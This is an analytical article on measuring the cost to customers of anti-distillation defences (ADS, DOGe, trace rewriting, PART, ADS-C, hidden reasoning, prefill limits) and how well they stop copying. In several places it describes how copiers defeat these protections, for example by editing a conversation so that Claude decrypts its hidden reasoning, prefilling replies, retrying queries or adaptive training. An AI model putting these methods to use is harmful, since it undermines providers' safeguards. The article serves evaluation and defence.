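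Attempts may not be independent either, for example at temperature 0 or when a detector has wrongly flagged the customer. A tester can avoid the formula by asking each question up to five times and counting the questions each teacher has solved after one, three and five attempts.

Retrying also requires the customer to know that the answer is wrong. A programmer can run a function on test cases, but someone asking about an unfamiliar point of law may have no way to check the reply. An increase in errors matters more for customers who can't check. On GSM8K, the share of wrong answers rises from 12.8% to 17.9% with ADS and 18.4% with PoE. A clear trace might reveal some of these mistakes, so a defence that garbles the trace can also leave customers unable to tell when to retry.

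### Features that providers withdraw

A typical benchmark sends a prompt and scores the reply. If the provider removes a feature that the benchmark never used, DC will be 0 even if many customers depended on it. Providers say that some of these restrictions are meant to prevent copying, but for others this is only a possible motive.

Anthropic openly restricts editing earlier parts of a conversation. Its API returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the customer's software sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a notice to developers, copiers could edit the conversation before such a block and get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning. The API now rejects a request if the instructions, tools or messages before the block have changed. This applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos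 5.2, and to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on four other models.

Anthropic acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses, such as summarising old messages to shorten a long conversation or changing the available tools partway through. Developers can choose to have the affected reasoning removed instead of getting an error, but Claude then answers without it and may write many more tokens. Anthropic offers replacements for the common kinds of edit, some still in beta. It also notes that leaving conversations unchanged lets the API reuse stored prompts, which makes replies cheaper and faster. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything.

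In the same notice, Anthropic says its measures against distillation include limits on moving reasoning from advanced models to less capable ones. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, if a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5, the new model continues without the earlier reasoning. A customer who switches to a cheaper model halfway through a task may therefore get worse results, and a benchmark of separate questions would not detect this.

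Full reasoning traces have disappeared more gradually. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its complete reasoning, and Anthropic introduced summaries with Claude 4, according to Amazon's cloud documentation, *Differences in thinking across model versions* (AWS, 2026). On newer models, even the summary is off by default. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Thinking*, explains that customers can switch the summary on but that no setting returns the original text. Some models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

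Anthropic's stated reason for the summaries is "preventing misuse", a phrase it was already using in June 2025. Misuse could include copying, but the phrase doesn't mention it. In its notice on preserved thinking, Anthropic says more specifically that it encrypts the reasoning to prevent distillation. The reason it gives for leaving out the summary is that the answer starts to appear sooner. Libon and colleagues note that providers summarise reasoning both to reduce delays and to make it harder to extract.

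Customers still pay for the reasoning they can't see. Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, so the output for a request with 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 200-token answer costs 10.4 cents, including 10 cents for the reasoning. Customers can't check the billed token count against the text they receive.

The evidence about motives is weaker for token probabilities, which show how likely each word and its alternatives were according to the model. Customers can use them to find uncertain answers or to set a threshold when sorting messages into categories. A copier can train a student model on them as well as on the chosen words, which gives the student more information per answer. Libon and colleagues report that many providers have restricted access to these probabilities because of extraction risks. That explanation comes from researchers rather than the providers, and extraction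 can include attacks other than distillation.

Prefilling let a customer write the first words of Claude's reply and have the model continue from there. An earlier Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended it for producing fixed data formats, skipping introductions and keeping a character consistent in role-play. Claude models from version 4.6 onwards reject prefilled replies. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* explains the change by saying that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses unnecessary. Preventing copying may have been a motive, but that is only a guess.

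The same guide suggests replacements, such as a feature that makes replies follow a set data format. Customers who want to resume an interrupted answer can put its last words in a new message and ask Claude to continue. Concern about copying could still have played a part in the decision, since a copier might prefill the start of a reasoning trace and get the model to complete it in the visible reply. Libon and colleagues tested ADS with and without prefilling to see whether access to the feature changes how well the defence works.

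Without better evidence, other restrictions shouldn't count as a cost of preventing copying. Opus 5.5, for instance, also rejects requests that force it to use a particular tool or that change its temperature, but Anthropic's developer guides don't link either restriction to distillation.

To measure the loss from a missing feature, a tester needs tasks that use it. For prefilling, the tester could compare how many replies have the required format with the old method and with its replacement. For restrictions on editing, the tester could replay long conversations from real software and record failed requests, extra tokens and completed tasks. The time developers spend rewriting their software is a separate, one-off loss.

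### What to report beside DC

- The median time and the slowest 5%, both to the first word and to the complete answer, with the hardware and number of simultaneous users.
- The number of tokens that customers pay for, including any hidden reasoning.
- The spread of readability scores and the median trace length for both teachers, with the judge's agreement with human raters for each defence.
- The share of questions solved after one, three and five attempts.
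- Each feature removed or restricted, the accounts affected, the provider's stated reason and the results of tasks that depend on the feature.

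## What published defences cost on a common scale

Papers on other defences usually report the teacher's accuracy instead of DC. When a paper gives the accuracy with the defence off and on, a single division converts the two scores to DC. Some papers give only one of the scores, or only the change, so the missing number has to come from another team's test of the same model.

Scores can be borrowed here because several teams defended the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (R1-7B), and tested it on GSM8K. Without a defence, it scored 87.22% in Allouah and colleagues' tests and 88.8% in the tests of trace rewriting described below, which used a corrected version of the benchmark called GSM8K Platinum. These undefended scores differ by 1.6 points, so a borrowed DC below about 0.02 gives very little information about the defence's effect.

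### Antidistillation sampling as first published

ADS needs an estimate of how much each possible next token would harm a student that trained on it. The direct method would be to train a stand-in student on the token, retest it, and repeat this for every token in the vocabulary before writing a single word. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. They calculate once which small change to the stand-in's weights would most increase its errors on a set of problems, and they store a second copy of the stand-in with that change. Then, for each possible token:

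harm estimate = (log-probability in the worsened copy − log-probability in the original copy) / size of the change

If a token is more likely under the worsened copy, training on it pushes a student's weights in the same harmful direction. The service multiplies the estimate by a strength setting, λ, adds the result to the teacher's log-probability and then picks a token as usual.

Savani and colleagues plot the teacher's accuracy against the student's for ADS and for a much simpler way of spoiling text, raising the temperature. Raising the temperature enough to push the student below the undistilled student's score cut the teacher's accuracy to about 20%. ADS pushed the student below that score with the teacher still at about 70%.

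The undefended teacher's score appears only in charts. The two percentages almost certainly refer to GSM8K, because the same teacher, undefended, scored only 61.78% on MATH in Allouah and colleagues' tests. With 87.22% as the reference, DC is about 0.20 for ADS and 0.77 for temperature. The choice of reference hardly affects the comparison, since any value from 82% to 95% puts ADS between 0.15 and 0.26 and temperature between 0.76 and 0.79.

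Temperature is a weak baseline, since no provider would sell a model that had lost three quarters of its accuracy. A DC of 0.20 is also a large loss, more than three times the 0.058 that Allouah and colleagues measured for ADS at a milder setting.

Savani and colleagues published sample answers that show what customers would see at different strengths:

- **Teacher accuracy 82.0% (DC about 0.06).** The teacher solves a problem about saving for a wallet in ordinary prose. It writes "1000 minus 95" before correcting itself and puts the stray word "Stingy" in front of the saver's name.
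- **Teacher accuracy 70.8% (DC about 0.19).** The trace for a problem about a painter's sales repeats the word "fiber" and apologises for not being designed to help with sales calculations. The answer after the trace then solves the problem correctly.
- **Teacher accuracy 28.4% (DC about 0.67).** The trace consists largely of word fragments in English and Chinese, but it ends with the right number.

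All three final answers are correct, so a scorer that checks only these gives each full marks. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) calls it "anti-distillation hacking" when a model still gives the correct final answer but degrades the reasoning before it in ways that make the trace harder to distil.

### DOGe

*DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) retrains only the teacher's last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for each token. One part of the training rewards correct text. The other part, weighted by a strength λ, pushes the teacher's probabilities away from those of small stand-in students, but only for tokens in the reasoning, not the final answer. Unlike ADS, DOGe adds no computation per token once the teacher is trained.

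Earlier "undistillable" teachers were also retrained to mislead students. Li and colleagues consider such methods useless against a copier who collects only text, because the methods depend on the student imitating the teacher's full set of probabilities.

Li and colleagues measured accuracy on four benchmarks after retraining the teacher on GSM8K problems. R1-7B gained 1.5% on GSM8K and 0.8% on MATH, but lost 2.4% on ARC-Challenge, which tests science, and 0.1% on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. Another teacher, Qwen3-8B, gained 2.1% on GSM8K and 1.3% on MATH. Li and colleagues show the underlying scores only in charts and don't specify in the text whether the changes are percentage points or proportions of the original scores. For R1-7B on GSM8K, DC is −0.015 if the 1.5% gain is a proportion, and −0.017 if it is 1.5 percentage points added to the borrowed baseline of 87.22%.

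Li and colleagues suggest that the defence made the teacher's reasoning more robust. Ordinary fine-tuning may explain the gain just as well, since the training also rewarded correct solutions to GSM8K problems. Separating the effects requires a teacher with the same fine-tuning but λ set to 0. The paper's theorem compares the defence with such a teacher, but its experiments use the original one. If fine-tuning alone would have added 3 points, the defence removed half of that gain, and its DC is about 0.017 instead of −0.017.

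The paper also contradicts itself about the training data. According to the main text, training on GSM8K protects the teacher's mathematics better than training on Tulu, a general collection of prompts, but in the appendix Tulu gives the larger gains on every benchmark.

A provider has little room for error when setting the defence's strength, λ. At 0.00001, the teacher performs almost as well as the original, and the default is 0.00003. At 0.0001, the accuracy of both teacher and student falls to nearly zero, so slightly more than tripling the default would raise the DC from about 0 to almost 1.

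Again, accuracy does not measure the damage to the reasoning. Li and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether the defended traces sounded natural, and it rejected 22, 31, 19 and 28% of them on the four benchmarks. These figures need checking, because the team reports a sample of 30 traces per benchmark and none of the four percentages is possible with 30 traces.

### Trace rewriting

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence in which a second model rewrites the teacher's finished trace. To find a good instruction for the rewriter, the team had another model propose candidates and tested each on stand-in students. The best instruction was to use an "esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon" that non-specialists will find hard to follow. The team scored candidates only by how much accuracy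 the students lost, so readability did not count toward the score.

Ma and colleagues report the teacher's GSM8K Platinum scores with the defence off and on, so their results are easy to convert to the common scale. R1-7B's score rose from 88.8% to 91.6% when gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, did the rewriting. They explain that the rewriter corrected some of the teacher's mistakes.

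The DC of −0.032 therefore reflects a much stronger model correcting a weaker model's output. When gpt-oss-120b served as the teacher, it scored 93.5% by itself. A provider that had this model could sell its answers directly, and a score of 91.6% is a loss compared with those answers, giving a DC of 0.020.

The fairer tests use a rewriter no stronger than the teacher. When R1-7B rewrote its own traces, its score fell from 88.8% to 88.1%, a DC of 0.008. When gpt-oss-120b rewrote its own, its score fell from 93.5% to 93.3%, a DC of 0.002. Without the results for each question, nobody can tell whether either drop is due to chance, but there is no sign of a large loss in accuracy.

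The gains on harder benchmarks were much bigger, about 22% on MATH and up to 34.7% on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. R1-7B could write at most 2,048 tokens on these benchmarks, which may have increased the gains because a strong rewriter could finish some of the traces that the limit cut off. If so, a customer whose service had no such limit would gain less.

The same paper tested watermarks, which change the teacher's word choice so that the provider can recognise a copy later. Two of them reduced R1-7B's accuracy from 88.76% to 69.03% and 71.15%, although watermarks aren't meant to make the text less useful for training. Their DCs are 0.22 and 0.20, as high as the DC of ADS at the point where ADS lowered the student's score below its undistilled level.

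Ma and colleagues also compared trace quality across three defences, using the same teacher and judge. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated 150 MATH traces from 1 to 5 for coherence, naturalness and readability. Because the scale starts at 1, the last column uses the floor-corrected DC formula.

| Traces | Overall rating | Loss of rating |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4.01 | – |
| Rewritten | 3.83 | 0.06 |
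| ADS | 2.71 | 0.43 |
| DOGe | 2.40 | 0.53 |

The ranking may depend on how the team configured the competing defences. For ADS, it chose a λ of 0.0868, 13 times the value at which Savani and colleagues' teacher fell to 28.4%. The two teams' programs may scale λ differently, so the higher value isn't necessarily the harsher setting. The judge is also not very consistent. The same model gave DOGe 4.48 for coherence on GSM8K in Ngo and Chattopadhyay's tests but only 2.91 in this team's.

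The good rating for rewritten traces and Allouah and colleagues' finding that most of the released ones had five words or fewer can both be true, because they seem to concern different datasets. The number of released pairs, 5,231, is the same as the number of GSM8K training problems that Ma and colleagues used, whereas the ratings come from MATH.

Defended text can meet Savani and colleagues' condition that it stay probable for the teacher and still be useless to a reader. Perplexity is low when a language model finds a text predictable, and DOGe's traces had the lowest perplexity of all, 1.42 compared with 2.33 for undefended traces, because they repeated phrases over and over.

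### Defences that leave the final answer alone

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) propose a defence called PART in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*. It removes remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait" from a reasoning trace and moves each intermediate conclusion in front of the steps that lead to it. People are used to reading a result before its proof, but a student model that learns to write the conclusion first has to guess it before doing the work. A model with 1.5 billion parameters does the rewriting, which adds about 4% to the computation for a teacher the size of DeepSeek-R1.

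PART doesn't touch the final answer, so on any benchmark that scores only final answers its DC is 0 by design. The same is true of replacing the trace with a short summary, which is the practice that Ding and colleagues want to improve on. DC can't distinguish between the two, so they measured how much of the trace survived:

- **Matching text.** They looked for each piece of the original trace in the new version and counted it as found if the similarity was at least 0.7 on a scale up to 1. PART kept 91% of the pieces and summaries kept 18%.
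- **Matching meaning.** They searched among all the rewritten traces and summaries for the closest match to each original. It was PART's version of the same trace in 90.1% of cases and the summary in 7.3%. This exaggerates the gap, because only the closest match counts. The average similarity was 0.950 for PART and 0.889 for summaries.
- **Readers' opinions.** In 31 questionnaires with four comparisons each, most people found PART about as informative as the original and clearly preferred it to a summary.

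None of these tests measures whether a reader can still follow the argument or find a mistake in it. Moving the conclusions around would leave most sentences intact, so similarity would stay high even if readers were confused.

Trace-Guard, the defence in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), mainly changes "thought anchors", the steps in a trace that most influence the rest of the reasoning. The paper criticises earlier defences for leaving text that is either visibly broken, like the "fiber" trace, or smooth but hard to understand, like an example containing the phrase "savings account vertical straight line". A misleading step could also mislead a customer, so for this defence it makes sense to pair DC with a test of whether readers who rely on the trace reach the right conclusion.

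Another approach protects the token probabilities instead of the text. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a matrix that transforms the teacher's raw token scores before the service returns them. Training adjusts the matrix to minimise conditional mutual information, roughly how much the scores still reveal about the prompt once the correct next token is known. The transformation doesn't affect customers who read only the most probable token, as long as that token stays in first place, but it may make the probabilities much less useful to customers who rely on them to find uncertain answers.

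### ADS-C and a cost of exactly zero

*ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) adapts ADS to protect the probabilities that an image classifier gives for each class on a fixed list. Customers mostly use the top class, but a copier can train a student model on all the probabilities.

Plain ADS worked badly in this setting. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the undefended teacher scored 71.23%. At λ = 0.5, the teacher lost 12.2 points (a DC of 0.17), while the student lost only 5.9. At λ = 3, the teacher scored 7.2% (a DC of 0.90). When λ was below about 0.1, the defence hardly affected either model.

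ADS failed because the top class leads by a wide margin on some images and a narrow one on others, and the defence pushes up rival classes without regard to the lead. At a λ of 0.5, it had already changed the top class for 26% of the images. ADS-C limits the strength separately for each image:

maximum strength = (lead of the top class − 0.05) / rate at which the rival catches up

The lead is the difference between the two log-probabilities, and the rate is how much that lead shrinks per unit of λ. ADS-C uses the lowest maximum λ among the rivals, kept between 0 and the λ that the provider requested. For example, if the top class leads by 2 and a rival closes the gap by 5 per unit, they tie at a λ of 0.4, so ADS-C stops at 0.39.

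The top class therefore never changes, so the accuracy-based DC is exactly 0 for every image. Ullah and Khojasteh found no difference in the teacher's accuracy beyond rounding error across 360 runs. The accuracy of students trained on the altered probabilities still fell from 47.3% to 30.0% on CIFAR-100.

The probabilities themselves can change a great deal. In one published example, the teacher gives "dog" a probability of 92%. ADS-C raises the probability of "ship" until it nearly equals that of "dog", so "dog" can have at most 51%. A customer who reads only the label notices nothing, but one who sends every image below 90% to a human checker now has to pay for a check that wouldn't have been needed without the defence.

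A copier can also ignore the probabilities. A student trained only on the top classes reached 47.0%, almost the same as one trained on undefended probabilities. For a language model that returns only text at temperature 0, the equivalent defence would never change the most probable token. The text would be identical with the defence on or off, so DC would be 0 and the copier would lose nothing.

### Equal strength or equal fidelity

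When two defences both have a DC of 0, testers can't tell from accuracy which one harms customers more. Ullah and Khojasteh argue that testers should then compare the defences at equal fidelity, where both alter the served probabilities by the same amount. They measure the alteration with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities. For example, changing a two-class prediction from 92% and 8% to 51% and 49% gives a KL divergence of about 0.4.

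One version of ADS-C adds a "softener", which lowers the teacher's confidence before the defence starts raising the scores of rival classes. At the same low λ, this version harmed students more than the original did, by up to 6.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 22.2 on CIFAR-10, a similar benchmark with 10 classes. At high λ, it harmed them less.

At equal fidelity, the softened version mostly lost its advantage at low strength. On CIFAR-100, the softener alone can cause a KL divergence of 0.49 while λ is still 0, and plain ADS-C harms students more at the same divergence. Plain ADS-C's advantage on CIFAR-100 grew from 1.0 point at a KL divergence of 0.5 to 3.8 points at 0.9. The softened version stayed ahead only below about 0.3, and by less than a point.

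The objection to comparing by λ applies to every defence in this section. λ is not a cost, because customers don't experience it and a provider can raise it at no expense. KL divergence at least describes what customers receive, but it doesn't measure usefulness either. When Ullah and Khojasteh concentrated the changes on images for which the teacher's predictions were already uncertain, the divergence rose sharply but students performed hardly any worse. Customers' losses might also depend more on which predictions change than on the total change. Calculating KL divergence also requires the probabilities from both versions of the teacher, which PART and trace rewriting don't produce because they edit finished text.

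ADS-C can also be used to check the formula for defences that alter only some answers. In one variant, the limit applied to 90% of the images and the other 10% got the full λ of 3. The DC at full strength is 0.90 on CIFAR-100, so the formula gives 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.09 for this variant. The teacher lost 6.4 points, which matches that DC of 0.09.

### The conversions side by side

"Borrowed" marks the undefended score from Allouah and colleagues' tests. "Chart" marks approximate values that Savani and colleagues give in a chart caption.

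| Defence | Teacher | Benchmark | Score off | Score on | DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised temperature | R1-7B | GSM8K | 87.2% (borrowed) | 20% (chart) | 0.77 |
| ADS | R1-7B | GSM8K | 87.2% (borrowed) | 70% (chart) | 0.20 |
| DOGe | R1-7B | GSM8K | 87.2% (borrowed) | 1.5 points higher | −0.017 |
| DOGe | Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | charts only | 2.1 points higher | about −0.02 |
| Rewriting by gpt-oss-120b | R1-7B | GSM8K Platinum | 88.8% | 91.6% | −0.032 |
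| Rewriting by the teacher | R1-7B | GSM8K Platinum | 88.8% | 88.1% | 0.008 |
| Rewriting by the teacher | gpt-oss-120b | GSM8K Platinum | 93.5% | 93.3% | 0.002 |
| PART | any | final answers only | unchanged | unchanged | 0 by design |
| ADS, λ = 0.5 | ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 71.2% | 59.0% | 0.17 |
| ADS, λ = 3 | ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 71.2% | 7.2% | 0.90 |
| ADS-C, λ = 3 | ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 71.2% | 71.2% | 0 |

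The safest comparisons are between rows from the same paper with the same teacher and benchmark. ADS harms users far less than raised temperature does for similar damage to the student, and ADS-C reduces accuracy less than plain ADS. In the R1-7B rows, which use two different rewriters, the apparent improvement depends on the stronger rewriter.

Because the table has only one row for each defence, it mostly compares the settings their developers chose and doesn't show that DOGe is much gentler than ADS. The ADS figure comes from the point at which the student fell below its undistilled score, while the DOGe figure comes from a default that its developers chose because it kept the teacher's accuracy high. Both defences can have almost any DC from about 0 upwards, depending on the setting.

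The DCs of two defences can be compared fairly only when both are adjusted to do the same damage to the same student. Ullah and Khojasteh made this comparison for plain ADS and ADS-C. To match the effect of ADS-C on students at a λ of 3, plain ADS has to lower the teacher's score by 27.5 points on CIFAR-100, 32.9 on CIFAR-10 and 22.2 on the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet. The undefended scores are 71.23%, 92.70% and 80.07%, so the DCs are 0.39, 0.35 and 0.28. The proportional loss is therefore greatest on CIFAR-100, although the loss in points is greatest on CIFAR-10.

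## Weighing the cost against the protection

Distillation cost (DC) covers only the customers' side of a defence. To decide whether the loss is worthwhile, a provider also needs to know how much the defence hinders copying. Jiang measures this with distillation effectiveness (DE), which for benchmark b is:

DE_b = S_b(student trained on defended answers) / S_b(student trained on undefended answers)

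A low DE means strong protection. As with DC, Jiang averages the values for the three benchmarks.

### DE and DC in DistillGuard

Jiang trained ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with identical settings, one on undefended answers and one for each of the nine defences. The benchmark columns show the students' scores.

| Defence | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | MT-Bench | Average DE | Average DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
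| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Truncation at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 0.985 | 0.014 |
| Wrong answers, 5% | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 0.979 | 0.017 |
| Rewording, strength 0.3 | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 0.990 | 0.030 |
| Rewording, strength 0.7 | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 0.978 | 0.034 |
| Truncation at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 0.986 | 0.046 |
| Wrong answers, 15% | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 0.962 | 0.052 |
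| Rewording, strength 1.0 | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 1.012 | 0.070 |
| Wrong answers, 30% | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 0.980 | 0.098 |
| Removal of the reasoning | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 0.811 | 0.311 |

On a chart with DC along the bottom and DE up the side, the ideal defence would be in the bottom left corner, and doing nothing is at the top left. Eight of the nine defences form an almost flat band to the right of doing nothing, with a DE between 0.962 and 1.012. The ninth, removing the reasoning, is lower and much further to the right.

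Jiang concludes that stronger protection always harms legitimate users more, but that pattern depends on one outlying defence. Among the other eight, the correlation between DC and DE is 0.15, so the defences that harmed users more protected slightly less, if anything.

One defence dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Making 5% of the answers wrong dominates four others: the lightest and the fullest rewording, truncation at 512 tokens, and making 30% of the answers wrong. Doing nothing also dominates full rewording, which harmed users and slightly raised the student's average score. Nothing dominates the other five defences.

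Most of the differences behind this ranking are too small to trust. On HumanEval+, the undefended student solved 150 problems, and every other student came within four of that. On MATH-500, the standard error of DE is about 0.04 if the two scores are treated as independent samples, so even the 0.935 for rewording at strength 0.7 could be due to chance. If each MT-Bench comparison is uncertain by about 0.2 points, the average DE has a standard error of roughly 0.02, and it falls more than two standard errors below 1 only when the reasoning is removed. Jiang also trained only one student per defence, so these estimates leave out the variation between training seeds.

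The MT-Bench scores for wrong answers are more suggestive, because they fall steadily as the share of wrong answers rises. The highest MT-Bench score, 8.41 for full rewording, may be partly due to the judge scoring a copy of itself trained on its own style.

On MATH-500, removing the reasoning left the student with 46% of its score (31.4%) and the teacher with 16% of its measured score (12.6%). By this measure, customers received worse answers than the copier's model produced. The 12.6% probably comes from faulty extraction or scoring, in which case the real loss to users could be close to zero. This would then appear to be the best defence by a wide margin, but only if the DE of 0.463 also represents real protection.

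### When there is no gain to protect

Before training on the teacher's answers, Jiang's student scored 68.4% on MATH-500, 94.5% on HumanEval+ and 8.04 on MT-Bench. After training on undefended answers, it scored 67.8%, 91.5% and 8.20. The copier had therefore paid for 10,000 answers and got a model that solved three fewer mathematics problems and five fewer programming problems, and scored 0.16 points higher on MT-Bench.

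DE can't be used to detect this because it compares two trained students and leaves out the undistilled one. If a perfect defence made the answers useless for training, the student would stay as it was. The defence's DE would then be 68.4/67.8 on MATH-500, 94.5/91.5 on HumanEval+ and 8.04/8.20 on MT-Bench, or 1.007 on average. That would rank it below eight of the nine defences that Jiang tested.

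Jiang gives the undistilled scores in an appendix and acknowledges that distillation brought only a marginal benefit, but still takes the DE values near 1 as evidence that most defences are ineffective. The experiment can't show whether the defences are effective, because copying hardly worked even without them.

The choice of teacher may be part of the problem. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, trained the base version of the same student on undefended answers from the same teacher, Qwen3-14B. The student's MATH-500 score fell from 64.2% to 38.2%. With a different teacher, Qwen2.5-14B after extra training, the student's score rose to 75.4%. Their training set-up differed from Jiang's, but a tester could use a similar pilot run to find a teacher that the student can learn from.

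A low DE can also be misleading. Jiang's student fell from 68.4% to 31.4% on MATH-500, losing more than half of its original accuracy. A copier who tested this student would discard it and go back to the undistilled model, having lost only time and money. Libon and colleagues make the same point about antidistillation sampling (ADS). If the altered answers push a student below its undistilled score, a copier would have no reason to use them.

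### The share of the gain removed

A better measure of protection starts from what the copier gains by using the teacher's answers:

share of gain removed = (U − D) / (U − B)

U is the score of a student trained on undefended answers, D is the score of one trained on defended answers, and B is the student's score without distillation. If B is 20%, U is 60% and D is 50%, copying without the defence adds 40 points and the defence removes 10 of them, a share of 0.25. The DE for the same scores is 0.83.

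A share of 0 means no protection, and 1 means the copier gained nothing. A tester should report values above 1 as "all of the gain", since a copier can always go back to the undistilled student.

The share is undefined when U equals B and meaningless when U is lower than B. When U is only slightly higher, the results are erratic. On MT-Bench, where the gain was 0.16 points, the share removed would be 75% for Jiang's lightest rewording and 356% for making 30% of the answers wrong, while full rewording would have more than doubled the gain. A tester should calculate the share only when the gain is clearly larger than its margin of error, and otherwise report that there was nothing to protect. The gain is not large enough on any of Jiang's three benchmarks.

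The value of B needs care because the copier may have better options than leaving the student untrained. Allouah and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B as the student, which scored 1.01% on MATH before training and 15.17% after training on undefended answers. ADS and Product of Experts (PoE) each reduced the trained score to about 9%, removing 44% of the gain. But the same student reached 11.25% after training only on the questions and final answers published in the MATH dataset. Both defended scores are below 11.25%, so compared with that option, the defences removed all of the gain.

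The format of the test also affects B. Javaheri and colleagues report that Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.8% on GSM8K in one experiment and 21.1% in another, both before any training. Different prompts probably explain most of this difference, since a model gets no credit for a correct solution if its answer isn't in the format the scorer accepts. The tester should find a prompt that suits the undistilled student, as a copier would. If B is too low, distillation will appear to teach abilities the student already had.

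### Students that make better use of the answers

Jiang's students were all passive, meaning their training treated every collected answer alike. Allouah and colleagues trained both passive and adaptive students on the same answers, but gave the most useful answers more weight when training the adaptive students. Without a defence, the two kinds of student scored about the same, roughly 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH.

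On GSM8K, ADS lowered the teacher's score by about 5 points. It lowered the passive student's score by 23 points, to 34%, but the adaptive student's by only 5, to 52%. PoE lowered the teacher's score by about 6 points, the passive student's by 18 and the adaptive student's by 7. The last two columns of the table show the student's drop in score divided by the teacher's.

| Benchmark | Defence | Teacher's loss | Passive student's loss | Adaptive student's loss | Ratio, passive | Ratio, adaptive |
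|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | ADS | 5.1 | 23 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K | PoE | 5.6 | 18 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| MATH | ADS | 0.6 | 6.2 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| MATH | PoE | 1.7 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

On GSM8K, ADS gives more protection than PoE for each point that users lose if the student is passive, but PoE gives more if the student is adaptive. ADS removes 41% of the student's gain in the passive case and 9% in the adaptive case, while PoE removes 32% and 13%.

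The reversal is uncertain. On GSM8K, the two adaptive students are only 2 points apart, about one standard error. On MATH, ADS has the higher ratio against both kinds of student, but its teacher lost so little that the ratio of 10.0 could easily have been half or twice as large. PoE had the higher ratio against both kinds of student when Allouah and colleagues generated new GSM8K answers with slightly stronger settings, but ADS did when they used a smaller stand-in student to run the defences.

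A provider therefore can't use these results to choose between ADS and PoE on accuracy alone. The loss of protection is much more consistent. In all these comparisons, the adaptive student recovered more than half of what the passive student lost to the defence. It made no new queries, so a more determined copier could probably recover more.

The ratios also leave out the size of the effect. A defence that lowers users' scores by 0.1 points and the student's by 1 point has a ratio of 10 but barely hinders copying. A defence can also have a good ratio because the benchmark missed part of the users' loss. The trace rewriting by Ma and colleagues, for example, raised the teacher's GSM8K score slightly and cut the student's from 57.7% to 8.6%. But since most of the released traces were only a few words long, much of the protection may have come from withholding the explanation from everyone.

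### Giving the copier as many attempts as a customer

Most tests of defences let the copier ask each question only once. Libon and colleagues argue that this limit is arbitrary. If a defence produces more wrong answers, customers will have to ask again, and a copier using the same service can do so too. They propose a "matched-utility budget", which gives the copier as many queries as legitimate users would need:

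copier's queries = number of questions × average attempts needed for a correct answer

Libon and colleagues used 5,231 questions from GSM8K. Under the simple retry formula used earlier, the copier gets a budget of about 6,000 queries when the teacher is undefended and 87% accurate. The budget rises to about 7,500 at 70% accuracy, the lowest level the researchers consider useful to customers. A defence multiplies the undefended budget by roughly 1/(1 − DC), so a DC of 0.20 gives the copier about 25% more queries.

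A copier who can replace spoiled answers makes it harder for a provider to get a good result just by strengthening a defence. A stronger setting spoils more answers, but the copier can then replace more of them.

With the matched budget, students recovered nearly all the accuracy they had lost to ADS at the stronger settings in the useful range. Libon and colleagues estimated this by interpolating between the budgets they had tested. They calculated the average number of attempts only from questions that the teacher solved within 16 tries, which was over 90% of them, so the true budget would be larger. They tested two queries per question directly, and this almost fully restored the student's accuracy at the three mildest settings.

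A simple clean-up of the collected text also raised students' scores above the undistilled level at all five settings in the useful range, without any extra queries. Letting the copier prefill the teacher's reply added about 5 points more. A provider should therefore test a defence with the features its API offers, and repeat the test when those features change.

The matched budget suits questions whose answers the copier can check. For an essay or a piece of advice, neither the copier nor the customer may know when to ask again. The matched budget is also only a minimum, because a large copying operation can make many more attempts than an ordinary customer. Libon and colleagues recommend basing the budget on what a copier could realistically spend, compared with alternatives such as training a similar model from scratch.

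### Reinforcement learning after distillation

A copier will probably keep training a model after distillation, so Javaheri and colleagues also trained the students with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts many problems and is trained to favour the kinds of answers that proved correct. They tested ADS at settings that lowered the teacher's score by 10, 30 and 86% (DCs of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.86). The table gives the students' average scores on GSM8K, Minerva Math and MATH-500 before and after RL.

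| Answers used for distillation | Qwen2.5-0.5B, before RL | Qwen2.5-0.5B, after RL | Llama-3.2-3B, before RL | Llama-3.2-3B, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Undefended | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| ADS, DC 0.10 | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| ADS, DC 0.30 | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| ADS, DC 0.86 | 13.1% | 34.3% | not tested | not tested |

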